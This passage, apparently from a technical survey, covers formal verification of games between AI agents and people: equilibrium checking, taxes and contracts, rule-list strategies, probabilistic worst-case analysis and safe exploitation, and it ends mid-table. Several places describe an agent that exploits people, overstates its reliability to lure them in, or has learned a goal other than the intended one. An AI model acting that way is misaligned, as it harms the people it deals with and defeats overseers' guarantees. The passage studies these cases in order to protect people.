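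EVE reports whether the game has an equilibrium and whether the claim holds in some or all equilibria. It can also list which agents achieve their goals and construct strategies that form an equilibrium.

One test case was a network of servers that keep copies of the same data. Each server either serves clients or exchanges updates, and it needs a partner to complete an exchange. Its goal is to exchange updates again and again, forever. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium, at least one server keeps returning to its clients.

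To find an equilibrium, EVE goes through the possible sets of winners, the agents that achieve their goals. For each loser, it works out the states from which the other agents together could keep that loser from ever achieving its goal. It then looks for a run that satisfies all the winners' goals and on which any loser that deviates ends up in one of those states, so no loser has a reason to deviate.

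People may be unable or unwilling to carry out these punishments. They would have to notice the deviation, coordinate a response and keep it up, even at the expense of their own goals. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) therefore also studies subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy must be a best response from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

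The result also depends on what the players can observe. Gutierrez and colleagues ran EVE and two other tools on a three-player game. Only EVE found an equilibrium, because it lets strategies depend on the other players' actions, while the other tools let them depend only on the resulting states. If a designer's assumption about what players observe doesn't match the real system, a tool that works correctly can still give a wrong answer about that system.

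### Where the cost comes from

The server example shows how fast the work grows. Gutierrez and colleagues ran it on a desktop computer and stopped any check that took longer than two hours.

| Servers | States in the model | Time for E-Nash | Time for A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 36 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 634 seconds | 336 seconds |
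| 7 | 128 | Over 2 hours | Over 2 hours |

The two other tools already ran out of time at five servers. A faster computer would probably raise the limit by only a few servers.

With general temporal-logic goals, both E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete. Even the best algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(2^n) for a problem of size n. That number is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

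Verification takes a lot of computation partly because of the agents' goals. EVE translates each temporal goal into an automaton that tracks whether the agent is still on course to achieve it. Combining these automata with the model can produce a game with doubly exponentially many states.

The rest of the complexity comes from the strategies. An ordinary check only has to find one bad run, but an equilibrium check has to establish what each agent could achieve against the others' possible responses. If two players take turns, and one wants a formula to be true while the other wants it to be false, the formula holds in every equilibrium exactly when the first player can force it to be true. Pnueli and Rosner showed in the 1980s that deciding whether a player can force such a result is 2EXPTIME-complete, so A-Nash is at least as hard.

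In these games of pure conflict, a yes answer to A-Nash means that a strategy exists with which the first player can beat any opponent, rational or not, though the player still has to find and follow it.

Restricting the goals makes the check take much less computation. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies goals written in a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1). Its formulas have the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those conditions keep recurring", for example "if customers keep asking for refunds, the shop keeps paying them".

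| Agents' goals | Specification | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| General temporal logic | General temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | General temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | General temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though they may take exponential time. Ordinary model checking of linear temporal logic is also in PSPACE. For NP problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may take very long to find one.

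A designer can express "never exploited" in GR(1) by making exploitation a permanent state, as in the game above. The person has then never been exploited exactly when "not exploited" holds infinitely often, so the game belongs to the NP-complete case.

For mean-payoff goals, the same work shows how to look for equilibria that are good for the worst-off player. This problem is also PSPACE-complete when the specification is in general temporal logic. A designer could use this search to check whether any equilibrium gives the weaker party a decent share, but the players might still settle on a worse one.

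For some goals, no algorithm can carry out rational verification in every case. This is true of Brice and colleagues' version when players must keep a running balance, such as fuel or money, from falling below zero.

### A verified promise that fails

In the game with the deal, the proof that the person is never exploited relies on the person staying out. A person who foresees exploitation but chooses by quantal response still enters sometimes. At λ = 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%, so the agent would exploit about 119 of every 1,000 such people offered the deal. At λ = 2, the number falls to about 18, and it stays above zero for any finite λ.

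People can also reason correctly and still enter. Someone who believes that the agent will be fair with probability 0.7 expects 2.1 from entering and 2 from staying out. Anyone who puts this probability above two thirds will enter every time, and the agent will exploit them every time. Equilibrium requires players to have correct expectations about each other as well as to choose well. The proof therefore doesn't protect a rational person from an agent that can persuade them the probability is above two thirds, perhaps by overstating its reliability.

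Brice and colleagues provide a method that a company might use to check a particular program before putting it on the market. They fix the strategy of one player, the leader, and ask whether the outcome meets the specification for every rational response by the others. Suppose the specification is that no one is ever exploited, and the leader is a program that exploits everyone who enters. Every rational person stays out, so the program passes.

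Rewording the specification does not help. The specification "if the person enters, the agent treats them fairly" also passes, because no rational person enters and the condition never applies. Ordinary model checking of the same program would find a counterexample, since it lets the person make any move. When a designer knows the agent's program, checking every move a person could make can therefore protect people better than assuming they are rational.

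Brice and colleagues deal with a related flaw. If no rational response to the leader exists, every claim about the rational responses is true and the program passes automatically. They propose checking the program instead against responses that are as close to rational as possible. This would not catch the exploiting program, because staying out is a rational response to it.

### Changing the agent's incentives

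An overseer who does not want to rely on people staying out can tax exploitation. With a tax of 2.5, the agent's payoff for exploiting the person falls from 3 to 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets for being fair. The game then has an equilibrium in which the person enters and the agent is fair.

The old equilibrium remains, however. If the agent still plans to exploit and the person stays out, neither gains by changing strategy alone. The agent never has to carry out its plan, so it never pays the tax. In Hyland's terms, a tax E-Nash implements a goal if the goal holds in at least one of the resulting equilibria, and A-Nash implements it if there are equilibria and the goal holds in all of them. The tax of 2.5 E-Nash implements "the person enters" but doesn't A-Nash implement it. If only subgame-perfect equilibria count, only the good outcome remains, because once the person enters, the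 agent prefers being fair to paying the tax.

The tax also makes the promise to the person much less fragile, because the promise now depends only on how the agent responds to the tax, not on how the person reasons. An agent that chooses its best action after entry will treat everyone who enters fairly, whether they entered by mistake, out of misplaced trust or after careful thought.

The agents in most of Hyland's models respond to taxes only up to a point. Each has a goal in logic that comes first, and it cares about costs only when comparing outcomes that are equally good for that goal. With c* as the highest cost the agent could incur, taxes included, its utility is

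- 1 + c* − cost if it achieves its goal, which is always at least 1
- −cost if it does not, which is never more than 0

Suppose a sales agent's goal is to close a deal, and exploiting the customer is cheaper than dealing fairly. A large enough tax on exploitation will make the agent deal fairly. But if its goal is to exploit the customer, no tax can deter it, because it will accept any cost to achieve its goal.

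### Fixed and adaptive schemes

Hyland compares taxes that depend only on the current state and actions with taxes that also depend on what has happened so far. The second kind is like a traffic light that reacts to traffic, which is harder to design than one on a fixed timer but can reduce queues.

In this model, costs are averages over an endless run, so Hyland can prove that fixed taxes influence agents only through actions they repeat forever. A single fine, however large, disappears in the average. The model therefore suits a long business relationship better than a one-off sale, where a single fine can matter a great deal.

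Some equilibria survive every fixed tax. Hyland calls these hard and the rest soft. In one example, two agents can alternate between two joint actions in either order. Both orders use each action equally often, so any fixed tax costs the agents the same on average either way, and an overseer cannot make one order more attractive than the other. A tax scheme with memory can record which order the agents started with and charge more for one of them.

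Finding a fixed tax that E-Nash implements a goal is 2EXPTIME-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as checking a game without taxes. An overseer can set the taxes so that all actions cost the same and only the agents' goals affect their choices. Hyland proves that every equilibrium possible under any fixed tax is also an equilibrium under this one, so checking this single case is enough to find out whether some tax works. The tax may be impractical, since it could charge people heavily just to make harmless actions as expensive as harmful ones.

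Hyland also develops a more general method for agents whose goals can be partly satisfied. It translates problems about incentives into a logic that can refer to strategies, so existing model-checking algorithms can solve them. The method can check a given incentive scheme (incentive verification) or design one automatically (incentive synthesis).

### Overseers who see only part of the game

Regulators and employers rarely see everything agents do. Hyland models this with one-shot games in which each agent sets some true-or-false variables. The overseer sees only some of these variables and offers a contract that pays agents according to what it sees. Agents again put their goals before money.

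An overseer can sometimes influence an action that it cannot see. One of Hyland's examples could describe two workers who each decide whether to do a task. The first worker's cost is 10 for doing the task and 1 for skipping it. The second worker's cost is 1 if both make the same choice and 2 otherwise. Without a contract, neither does the task. The employer wants the second task done but can see only the first. If the employer pays the first worker more than 9 to do the first task, the second worker will do the second task without being paid. Hyland notes that in such cases workers can profit from controlling what the employer sees.

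Hidden actions make it harder to remove bad equilibria. To remove one, the overseer has to pay some agent enough to prefer a different choice. When there are several to remove, the payments can conflict. An agent might need a higher payment at each step of a chain of choices, but if the overseer can't tell the last choice from the first, it has to pay the same for both. Hyland proves that an overseer can remove a whole set of equilibria exactly when it can find better choices for the agents that don't create such a loop for any single agent. The payments in Hyland's construction can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

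Most of these problems are easier than those with temporal goals, though still hard.

| Question for the overseer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the goal hold in some equilibrium that fits what I saw? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the goal hold in every equilibrium that fits what I saw? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a contract that makes the goal hold in some equilibrium? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a contract that makes the goal hold in every equilibrium, with at least one existing? | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

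The symbols count alternations between "there is" and "for every". The third question asks whether there is a contract and a set of choices such that, for every change an agent could make, the agent gains nothing. The last asks whether there is a contract such that, for every set of choices, either the goal holds or there is an agent who would gain by changing. This third layer makes the problem harder, unless these complexity classes turn out to be equal. Earlier work had placed the full-observation version of this last question one level too low, an error Hyland corrects. Guaranteeing that nothing bad can happen in equilibrium is therefore harder than making something good possible, even when the overseer sees everything.

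The second question can mislead an overseer who watches people. Suppose that, in the original game without a tax, the overseer sees the person enter and asks whether the person is safe from exploitation. No equilibrium includes entry, so no equilibrium that fits the observation violates the goal. The formal answer is therefore yes, even though the agent is about to exploit the person. An overseer should first check whether any equilibrium fits what it saw and, if none does, stop relying on the assumption that everyone is rational.

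### How well the assumption fits each side

Assuming rationality is more reasonable for an artificial agent than for a person, because developers often train agents to maximise a stated reward, and training removes many of the mistakes that would lower it. Brice and colleagues add a practical argument for the assumption that also applies to people. It may be impossible to describe how a person or a complex robot will behave in every situation, but it can be easier to state their goals.

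Even so, artificial agents do not always choose as theory predicts, as the experiment on overstated confidence showed. With a tax of 2.5, an agent that erred by quantal response at λ = 1 would still exploit 38% of the people who entered the deal, because being fair earns it only 0.5 more than exploiting them. A tax of 6 would reduce this to about 2%. An equilibrium check does not distinguish between the two taxes, because it depends only on which action earns more, not on how much more. A designer who wants a guarantee to hold up when agents err therefore needs a large difference in payoff between the two actions, as well as a proof.

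A trained agent may also have learned a different goal from the one in the model, and its developer's intentions are not enough to establish what that goal is. A tax on exploitation works if the agent wants money, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that has learned to value closing deals even at a loss.

People violate the assumption of rationality often enough to make the proofs unreliable. In most of the games that Wright and Leyton-Brown studied, some people made moves that no Nash equilibrium allows. People may do better with higher stakes or more practice, but a claim that something never happens fails if even a few of them make the wrong move. Rational verification also makes safety depend on the person in the deal acting rationally, so it doesn't protect those who most need it.

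Hyland hopes that future software might turn goals written in a high-level language into verified incentive schemes, but expects the amount of computation required to restrict such methods mainly to small, well-defined settings. Hyland also recognises that perfect rationality often describes real agents poorly, and devotes the second half of the thesis to the models of effort, habit and attention described earlier. The results on taxes and contracts are in the first half and assume perfectly rational agents, so they do not cover a customer who enters the deal out of habit or because a seller has drawn attention to the possible gain.

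## Verification that models human limits

Two other verification methods take human limits into account instead of assuming that people choose perfectly. One looks for a strategy simple enough for a person to follow and checks that it works whatever the other side does. The other describes the person's choices with probabilities and computes the worst outcome any agent could cause. Both cover every possible behaviour of the agent, so their results still hold against a more capable one. The results may not hold if the person departs from the strategy or from the assumed probabilities.

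### What one side can enforce

Suppose a buyer haggles over a lamp. In each round the seller names a price or ends the talks, and the buyer accepts, waits for another offer or walks away. A buyer who accepts any price of at most 10 and otherwise walks away will never pay more than 10. As long as the buyer keeps to this rule, the limit holds against every seller, even one that knows the rule and has learned from a million other sales.

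Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), developed by the computer scientists Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, can express such claims. Its formulas have the form "this group can enforce this condition". For example, ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ G(paid ≤ 10) means that the buyer has a strategy that always keeps the amount paid at 10 or below, whatever the other players do. The claim therefore doesn't depend on the other players' goals or abilities.

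The formula ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ F(has lamp) is false because the seller can end the talks. If the seller had to keep making offers, the buyer could secure the lamp by accepting any price. But the buyer still couldn't secure it for 10 or less, since the seller could ask for 11 in every round. The buyer alone can guarantee not paying more than 10, but needs the seller's cooperation to get the lamp within that limit. A seller who guesses the limit can charge exactly 10 every time without violating the guarantee.

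### Strategies short enough for a person

In ATL, a strategy can be any function from states to actions. For a system with millions of states, this could be a table with millions of entries, which a computer can follow but a person cannot. In *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2017) therefore proposed considering only natural strategies, which are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The player follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so there is always a rule to follow.

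The size of a natural strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting brackets. Jamroga and colleagues give the example of a ticket machine:

| Condition | Action | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected | Select a ticket | 5 |
| ¬ticket ∧ selected | Pay | 4 |
| Always true | Wait | 1 |

This list has size 10. The player reaches the second rule only if the first does not apply, so the second rule's condition can be just "¬ticket", which reduces the size to 8. The buyer's rule for the lamp has size 2 if the model treats "the price is at most 10" as a single basic fact.

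Natural ATL, or NatATL, adds a limit k on strategy size to the ATL operator. The formula ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩^≤2 G(paid ≤ 10) means that the buyer can enforce the price limit with a natural strategy of size at most 2. The size limit applies only to the buyer, and the seller can use any strategy. If the formula is false for some k, no natural strategy of size at most k works against every seller, but the buyer may still do well against a particular one.

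To check such a formula, an algorithm goes through the possible lists up to size k. For each list, it deletes from the model every move the list forbids, then uses ordinary model checking to see whether all the remaining runs meet the goal. For the lamp, it deletes "accept" wherever the price is above 10, so no remaining run leads to a payment of more than 10. When the formula holds, the algorithm has also found a list the buyer can use.

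For a fixed k, the time grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves in the model. But the number of lists can grow as fast as n^(k²), where n is the number of basic facts. With ten facts, this bound is 10,000 for k = 2 and 10^100 for k = 10.

### Memory, chance and effort

A buyer may want to give the seller three chances before leaving. A list that looks only at the current state cannot do this unless the model counts the offers, because the first high offer looks the same as the third. Jamroga and colleagues therefore also allow conditions on the whole history, written as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. The buyer could then use this list:

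| Condition | Action | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The latest price is at most 10 | Accept | 4 |
| The last three prices were all above 10 | Walk away | 8 |
| Always true | Wait | 2 |

This list has size 14, keeps the price limit and ends the talks after at most three offers. In ordinary ATL, by contrast, a player who can see the full current state cannot enforce anything more by remembering the past.

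A short condition on the history can require a lot of memory. The condition "the price six offers ago was at most 10" has 16 symbols, but to apply it in every round, the buyer has to remember which of the last seven prices were at most 10, which is one of 128 possible patterns. Jamroga and colleagues prove that lists of rules with such conditions can describe the same strategies as the kind of automata used to model players with little memory, sometimes much more briefly. The size of a list is therefore a poor measure of how much a person has to remember.

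*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to systems where actions can fail by chance and lists can choose actions at random. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors needs this extension. The list for it is one of the simplest possible by size, because size counts only conditions and its one condition is always true. But people are bad at choosing at random, so they may find this list harder to follow than a longer one without randomness.

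In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) add two more features in a logic called HumanATL[F]. First, each action uses up part of a budget that never refills. If every extra round of haggling takes one unit of effort and the buyer has only one, the buyer cannot use the list that may wait twice. Second, basic facts can be partly true. A price of 6 might be a bargain to degree 1, a price of 8 to degree 0.5 and a price of 10 to degree 0. A list secures a statement to the lowest degree the statement has on any run the list allows. A buyer who accepts only prices of 8 or less therefore secures "any purchase is a bargain" to degree 0.5. Holding out for 6 secures it to degree 1 but makes a deal less likely.

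The table compares how hard these logics are to check. A computer that gets instant answers to NP problems can solve a Δ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time, and Δ₃ᵖ is one level harder. EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory.

| Logic | Rules depend on | k fixed in advance | k part of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatATL | Current state | In P | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| NatATL | History | In Δ₂ᵖ | In Δ₃ᵖ |
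| HumanATL[F] | Current state | In P, if the budget is fixed too | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| HumanATL[F] | History | | In PSPACE |
| Stochastic version, no random choices in lists | Either | | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stochastic version, random choices in lists | Either | | In EXPSPACE |

Most of these problems are much easier than equilibrium checking with general temporal-logic goals, partly because these logics allow only simpler goals. *Natural strategic ability*, the journal version of the first NatATL paper, reports that restricting players to natural strategies also makes equilibrium checking itself significantly easier. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) applies natural strategies to markets where advertisers bid repeatedly. It uses a richer logic in which formulas can refer to individual strategies, and checking these formulas is PSPACE-complete.

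### Tools that find the rules

In *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024) added NatATL to VITAMIN, an open-source model checker for systems with several agents. The tool tries the shortest lists first, so it also finds the length of the shortest list that works. In nearly 1,000 tests, its answers matched those of VITAMIN's ordinary ATL check, allowing for goals that need longer lists than the limit permits. This agreement makes serious programming errors less likely but does not prove the tool correct.

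When rules depended only on the current state, response times stayed steady even for models with millions of states. Response times rose with the size limit and the number of cooperating agents. The tool was slowest when no list worked, because it had to try them all. Aruta, Malvone and Murano avoid some of this work by running the ATL check first, since no short list can enforce a goal that a player with unlimited strategies cannot.

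For rules that depend on history, the tool searched only five steps ahead in these tests. A search this shallow generally cannot rule out something happening later. For HumanATL[F], Aruta, Improta and colleagues prove that a certain search depth is always enough for goals of the form "this until that". With one player, ten states, a size limit of 2 and a budget of 5, that depth is 15,360 steps. A much shallower search may be enough in practice, but their tests also stopped at five steps.

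NatATL measures a strategy's size in symbols, but the tests of its tool used a size limit of 10 on the grounds that people would struggle to keep track of more than ten rules. The paper's own list for buying a coffee has only three rules but a size of 13. The main example for HumanATL[F], in which a drone carries cargo past a hostile one, also counts rules, although the definition counts symbols. Whether a strategy is within human limits can therefore depend on whether the limit counts rules or symbols.

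In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026), the open language model Qwen3-32B generates a list from a description of the game, and VITAMIN checks it. If VITAMIN rejects the list, the language model gets an explanation and can try again. The language model's mistakes cannot produce a false guarantee, because the system accepts only lists that VITAMIN has verified.

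The researchers built 4,211 test problems and reported results for 1,411 of them. The system was right on 92%. The rest were 41 rejected lists and 72 cases where it found no list although a player with unlimited strategies could have reached the goal. Some of those 72 may not be errors, since there may have been no list within the size limit. The researchers also left out 51 cases where the language model's answer was unusable, often because it ran out of space. Counting these as failures would lower the score to about 89%.

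The system handled games with 50 states, 11 cooperating agents and a size limit of 100 in about 200 seconds. An earlier tool that searches for lists systematically ran out of time at 14 states, three agents and a limit of 10. The new system is faster because it does not try to prove that no list exists. That matters little to a buyer who wants a rule that works, but a regulator who needs to know whether buyers can protect themselves at all still needs a complete search. A list of size 100 would also be too long for most people to remember.

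### How much effort a voter needs

*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020) applies the method to vVote, an electronic voting system that the Australian state of Victoria used in 2014. A voter marks a ballot that lists the candidates in random order, destroys the part with the names and keeps the rest as a receipt. The voter can later compare the receipt with a public website to check that the system recorded the vote correctly. This check protects the election only if enough voters do it, so the researchers wanted to know how much effort it takes.

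They wrote four lists of rules for the voter:

| What the voter does | Size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and checks the receipt in a single step | 15 | 9 |
| Also makes two optional checks | 21 | 13 |
| Votes and checks the serial number and the marks separately | 17 | 11 |
| Votes and checks every symbol separately | 29 | 11 + 2n + 2m |

Here n is the length of the serial number and m is the number of candidates. With ten symbols and eight candidates, the last list takes 47 steps. The model checker UPPAAL confirmed within seconds that each list achieves its purpose.

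The first, third and last lists describe nearly the same task in increasing detail, but their sizes range from 15 to 29. Comparing two voting systems by the size of the voter's list therefore requires modelling both at the same level of detail. The size of the last list stays at 29 however long the serial number is, although longer numbers take more work to compare. The number of steps reflects this extra work, which is why Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone recommend also considering time and other demands on the voter.

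The researchers also wrote lists for an attacker. A list for threatening a voter, demanding the vote and punishing disobedience has size 16. A list for infecting the voting machine and replacing the vote has size 6. The measure ignores how hard each action is to carry out, although hacking a voting machine probably requires much more skill than threatening a relative.

The limit has a different effect when it applies to the attacker. One requirement is that voters cannot prove to an attacker how they voted, even if they want to. The study expresses this by requiring that the voter and attacker have no joint strategy of size at most k that reveals the vote. This guarantee may fail against a more capable attacker, who could use a longer strategy. To get a guarantee that holds against every attacker, a designer has to limit only the strategies of the people it protects.

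### Computing the worst case for a modelled person

The other method needs a description of what the person will probably do. It is usually based on a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state and the probabilities of where each action leads. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), researchers typically use such models to study an agent in a random environment, which here is the person. Tools such as PRISM can then compute the highest or lowest probability of an event over all the agent's possible policies, as *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) explains.

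Suppose a person plays ten rounds of the game with the deal from the previous section, foresees exploitation and chooses by quantal response. If the chance of entering is p in each round, the person avoids exploitation in all ten rounds with probability (1 − p)^10.

| λ | Chance of entering in one round | Highest chance of at least one exploitation in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 96% |
| 1 | 12% | 72% |
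| 2 | 1.8% | 17% |

The verification result for the same agent therefore depends on λ, which the designer has to estimate from data. To guarantee a chance of at most 1%, the designer would need evidence that λ is at least about 3.45.

The designer doesn't have to know λ exactly. If the chance of entering never exceeds 12% in any round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the chance of at least one exploitation in ten rounds is at most 72%. This bound also holds for people whose reliability varies from round to round, but it can fail if the agent talks people into entering more often than that. At λ = 1, a person who believes that fair treatment is 70% likely enters 52% of the time. If nothing changes that belief, an agent that always exploits is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten rounds.

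A more realistic model lets the person react to the agent's behaviour. Suppose that, at λ = 1, the person enters 12% of the time at first. After a fair deal, the person expects fairness and enters 73% of the time, until the agent exploits them and the rate falls back to 12%. An agent that maximises its own total payoff will then treat the person fairly for eight rounds and exploit them in the last two. The trained trustee in the earlier experiment also paid well early on and returned nothing at the end.

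| Agent | Chance of at least one exploitation | Person's average gain compared with always staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits at every opportunity | 72% | −2.4 |
| Maximises its own payoff | 67% | +1.1 |

The two agents look almost equally bad if the specification is "never exploited", but the person gains from dealing with one and loses to the other. A designer who cares about the person's overall result should compute that result as well, which PRISM can do if the model includes payoffs.

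Researchers have used this method mostly for people who work with robots. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) treats a person in a home as a random environment and computes the lowest probability that a domestic robot succeeds. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a model of a surveillance drone's camera operator, whose accuracy depends on skill, workload and fatigue. Such factors would also matter in a negotiation, since a tired buyer in the tenth round may choose less carefully than in the first.

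Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, started from an established model that assigns a learned value to each action a person could take in a situation. They turned it into a Markov decision process but left the person's behaviour open where the model did not determine it. They then added a robot and used PRISM to find its best policy by solving a two-player game. Leaving some behaviour open is also useful for protecting people, because where data are lacking, a designer can allow for any choice instead of inventing a probability.

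### Payoffs that depend on expectations

People may care about what they expected as well as what they get. A low offer hurts more if it seems unkind, and someone may give up money to punish the person who made it. Psychological games model this by letting a player's payoff depend on beliefs about what the players will do. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) extended the PRISM-games tool to analyse psychological games.

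One of their examples is an ultimatum game in which one player proposes a split of 10 and the other accepts or rejects it. A fair offer gives each player 5, and a greedy one gives the proposer 9 and the other player 1. If the other player rejects a greedy offer, neither gets anything. A number for each player measures how much they care about returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. When both numbers are 0, a greedy offer that the other player accepts is an equilibrium. When both are 1, the tool selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is a fair offer that the other player accepts. A person's readiness to punish can therefore improve the offer they get, if the proposer knows about it.

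In another example, a pedestrian decides whether to cross the road while a car with the right of way decides whether to slow down. The parameter μ measures how strongly the pedestrian fears a penalty for crossing illegally. At μ = 2, in one equilibrium, the pedestrian crosses half the time and the car keeps its speed a quarter of the time, so both happen together in one case out of eight. Above μ = 4, the pedestrian waits in the only remaining equilibrium. A proof of safety would therefore depend on an estimate of how afraid pedestrians are, just as the results for the repeated deal depend on λ.

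The method makes human goals more realistic but still assumes equilibrium, so it does not cover a person who misjudges an agent. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also restrict beliefs to the choices in the current state, so their tool cannot represent someone who rejects an offer today because of a promise broken yesterday unless the designer records that history in the state.

The researchers did this for a ten-round version of the crossing game, where counters track past choices. The model had 506 states, and the slowest settings took about a minute. It could have too many equilibria to compute all of them, so the researchers averaged over a random sample. Such averages can reveal trends, but they do not rule out a dangerous equilibrium outside the sample.

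### Evidence from people

The studies of natural strategies rely on psychological research into how people learn concepts defined by logical conditions. That research supports the idea that shorter conditions are easier to learn, but it does not support any particular size limit in a game against a skilled opponent. None of the studies of natural strategies tested whether people find the lists, remember them or follow them under pressure. Researchers worked out the voting lists by hand, and the other evaluations measured computing time and correctness.

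A proof that a simple strategy exists protects people only if someone tells them about the strategy and they trust the advice. In the experiment described earlier, Dezfouli and colleagues had an adversary steer people between two squares. People could have resisted by always choosing the same square, which is among the shortest natural strategies possible. But they had little chance of discovering that this was safe, and the adversary did influence their choices.

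People can also make mistakes with instructions they are trying to follow. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2021), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, model a person who carries out a given policy but sometimes confuses one situation with another. They support the model's assumptions with studies of people, making it the best-tested model of rule-following described here. Their method can select a policy that people are less likely to get wrong, even if it would be worse with perfect execution. But the setting is a single person doing a task such as warehouse work, whereas an opponent in a negotiation may deliberately make situations easy to confuse.

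Strategies that NatATL treats as equally good can carry different risks when people make mistakes. The buyer of the lamp can respond to a price above 10 by walking away or by waiting for a better offer. Both lists have size 2, and a buyer who follows either one perfectly never pays more than 10. Suppose the buyer has a 1% chance of accepting any high offer by mistake. A buyer who walks away faces at most one high offer, so the risk of overpaying is at most 1%. A seller can make 100 high offers to a buyer who waits, which raises the risk to 63%. The seller also chooses the price, so a single mistake could cost the buyer far more than 10.

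## Guarantees on how much a player can lose

A price limit either holds or fails, and a single mistake could make the buyer of the lamp pay far more than 10. In some games, a player can instead be guaranteed a minimum average payoff, whatever the other side does. A small mistake by the player then usually lowers that minimum only slightly. These guarantees need no model of the opponent, so they hold against agents of any ability.

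### Checking a strategy and finding one

Suppose a person and an opponent repeatedly play the following zero-sum game. The numbers are the person's winnings, which the opponent pays.

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays Top | 2 | −1 |
| Person plays Bottom | −1 | 1 |

An adviser tells the person to play Top 40% of the time, at random. The person can check this advice with two sums:

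- Against Left, the average is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.
- Against Right, the average is −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

If the opponent mixes Left and Right, the average is still 0.2. The person therefore wins 0.2 a round on average against anyone.

The person doesn't need to know where the 40% came from or trust the adviser, who could even be the opponent. If the advice had been to play Top 60% of the time, the sums would have been 0.8 against Left and −0.2 against Right, and the person would have seen that they would lose on average against Right.

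The adviser can also prove that no strategy secures more. If the opponent plays Left 40% of the time, Top and Bottom both earn the person exactly 0.2 on average. The maximin value is therefore 0.2, and the complete proof consists of two percentages and four sums.

Finding the 40% takes a little algebra here, but in larger games it requires solving a large optimisation problem. Checking a strategy requires only finding the opponent's best response to it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, timed both steps in small poker and dice games. Computing a strategy took between 4 and 35 seconds, and checking its worst case took between 3 and 22 milliseconds. A weaker party can therefore verify advice it could not have worked out itself. In very large games, however, even an exact check is infeasible. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has about 10^161 decision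 points (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

As in rock-paper-scissors, the person must also choose at random, and counting how often they play each move cannot confirm that they do. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) therefore proposes a statistical test of whether a player's record fits a given random strategy.

### Exploiting mistakes without giving up the guarantee

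As the rock-paper-scissors example showed, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy may gain little from an opponent's mistakes, and one who departs from it to exploit those mistakes usually becomes exploitable too.

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) called a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case average payoff is within ε of the game's value. The paper's algorithm adjusts ε during play, but was proved safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) conjectured that no player could exploit an opponent without putting the game's value at risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) disproved that conjecture.

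Their solution, as Jeary and Turrini describe it, is to gamble only what the opponent has given away. An opponent makes a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player. In poker, for example, folding the best possible hand to a bet is a gift, because staying in would have earned more against an equilibrium player.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, and every reply to that strategy earns 0, so every reply is a best response. The game with Top and Bottom has no gifts either, because Left and Right do equally well against the 40% mixture.

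Without gifts, a player who wants to keep the guarantee cannot exploit an opponent. Against the person from the first section, who plays rock 40% of the time, a program that always plays paper earns 0.1 a round. But the person could play scissors the first time the program tries this and play uniformly ever after, and the program would never recover its loss.

Now suppose the opponent has a fourth move, passing, which gives the program 1 point. The program keeps a running total of the opponent's gifts, starting at zero. After each round, it adds its strategy's average payoff against the opponent's move, minus the game's value, which is still 0. It may play an exploiting strategy only if that strategy's worst-case loss is no more than the current total.

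| Round | Program's strategy | Opponent's move | Change | Account |
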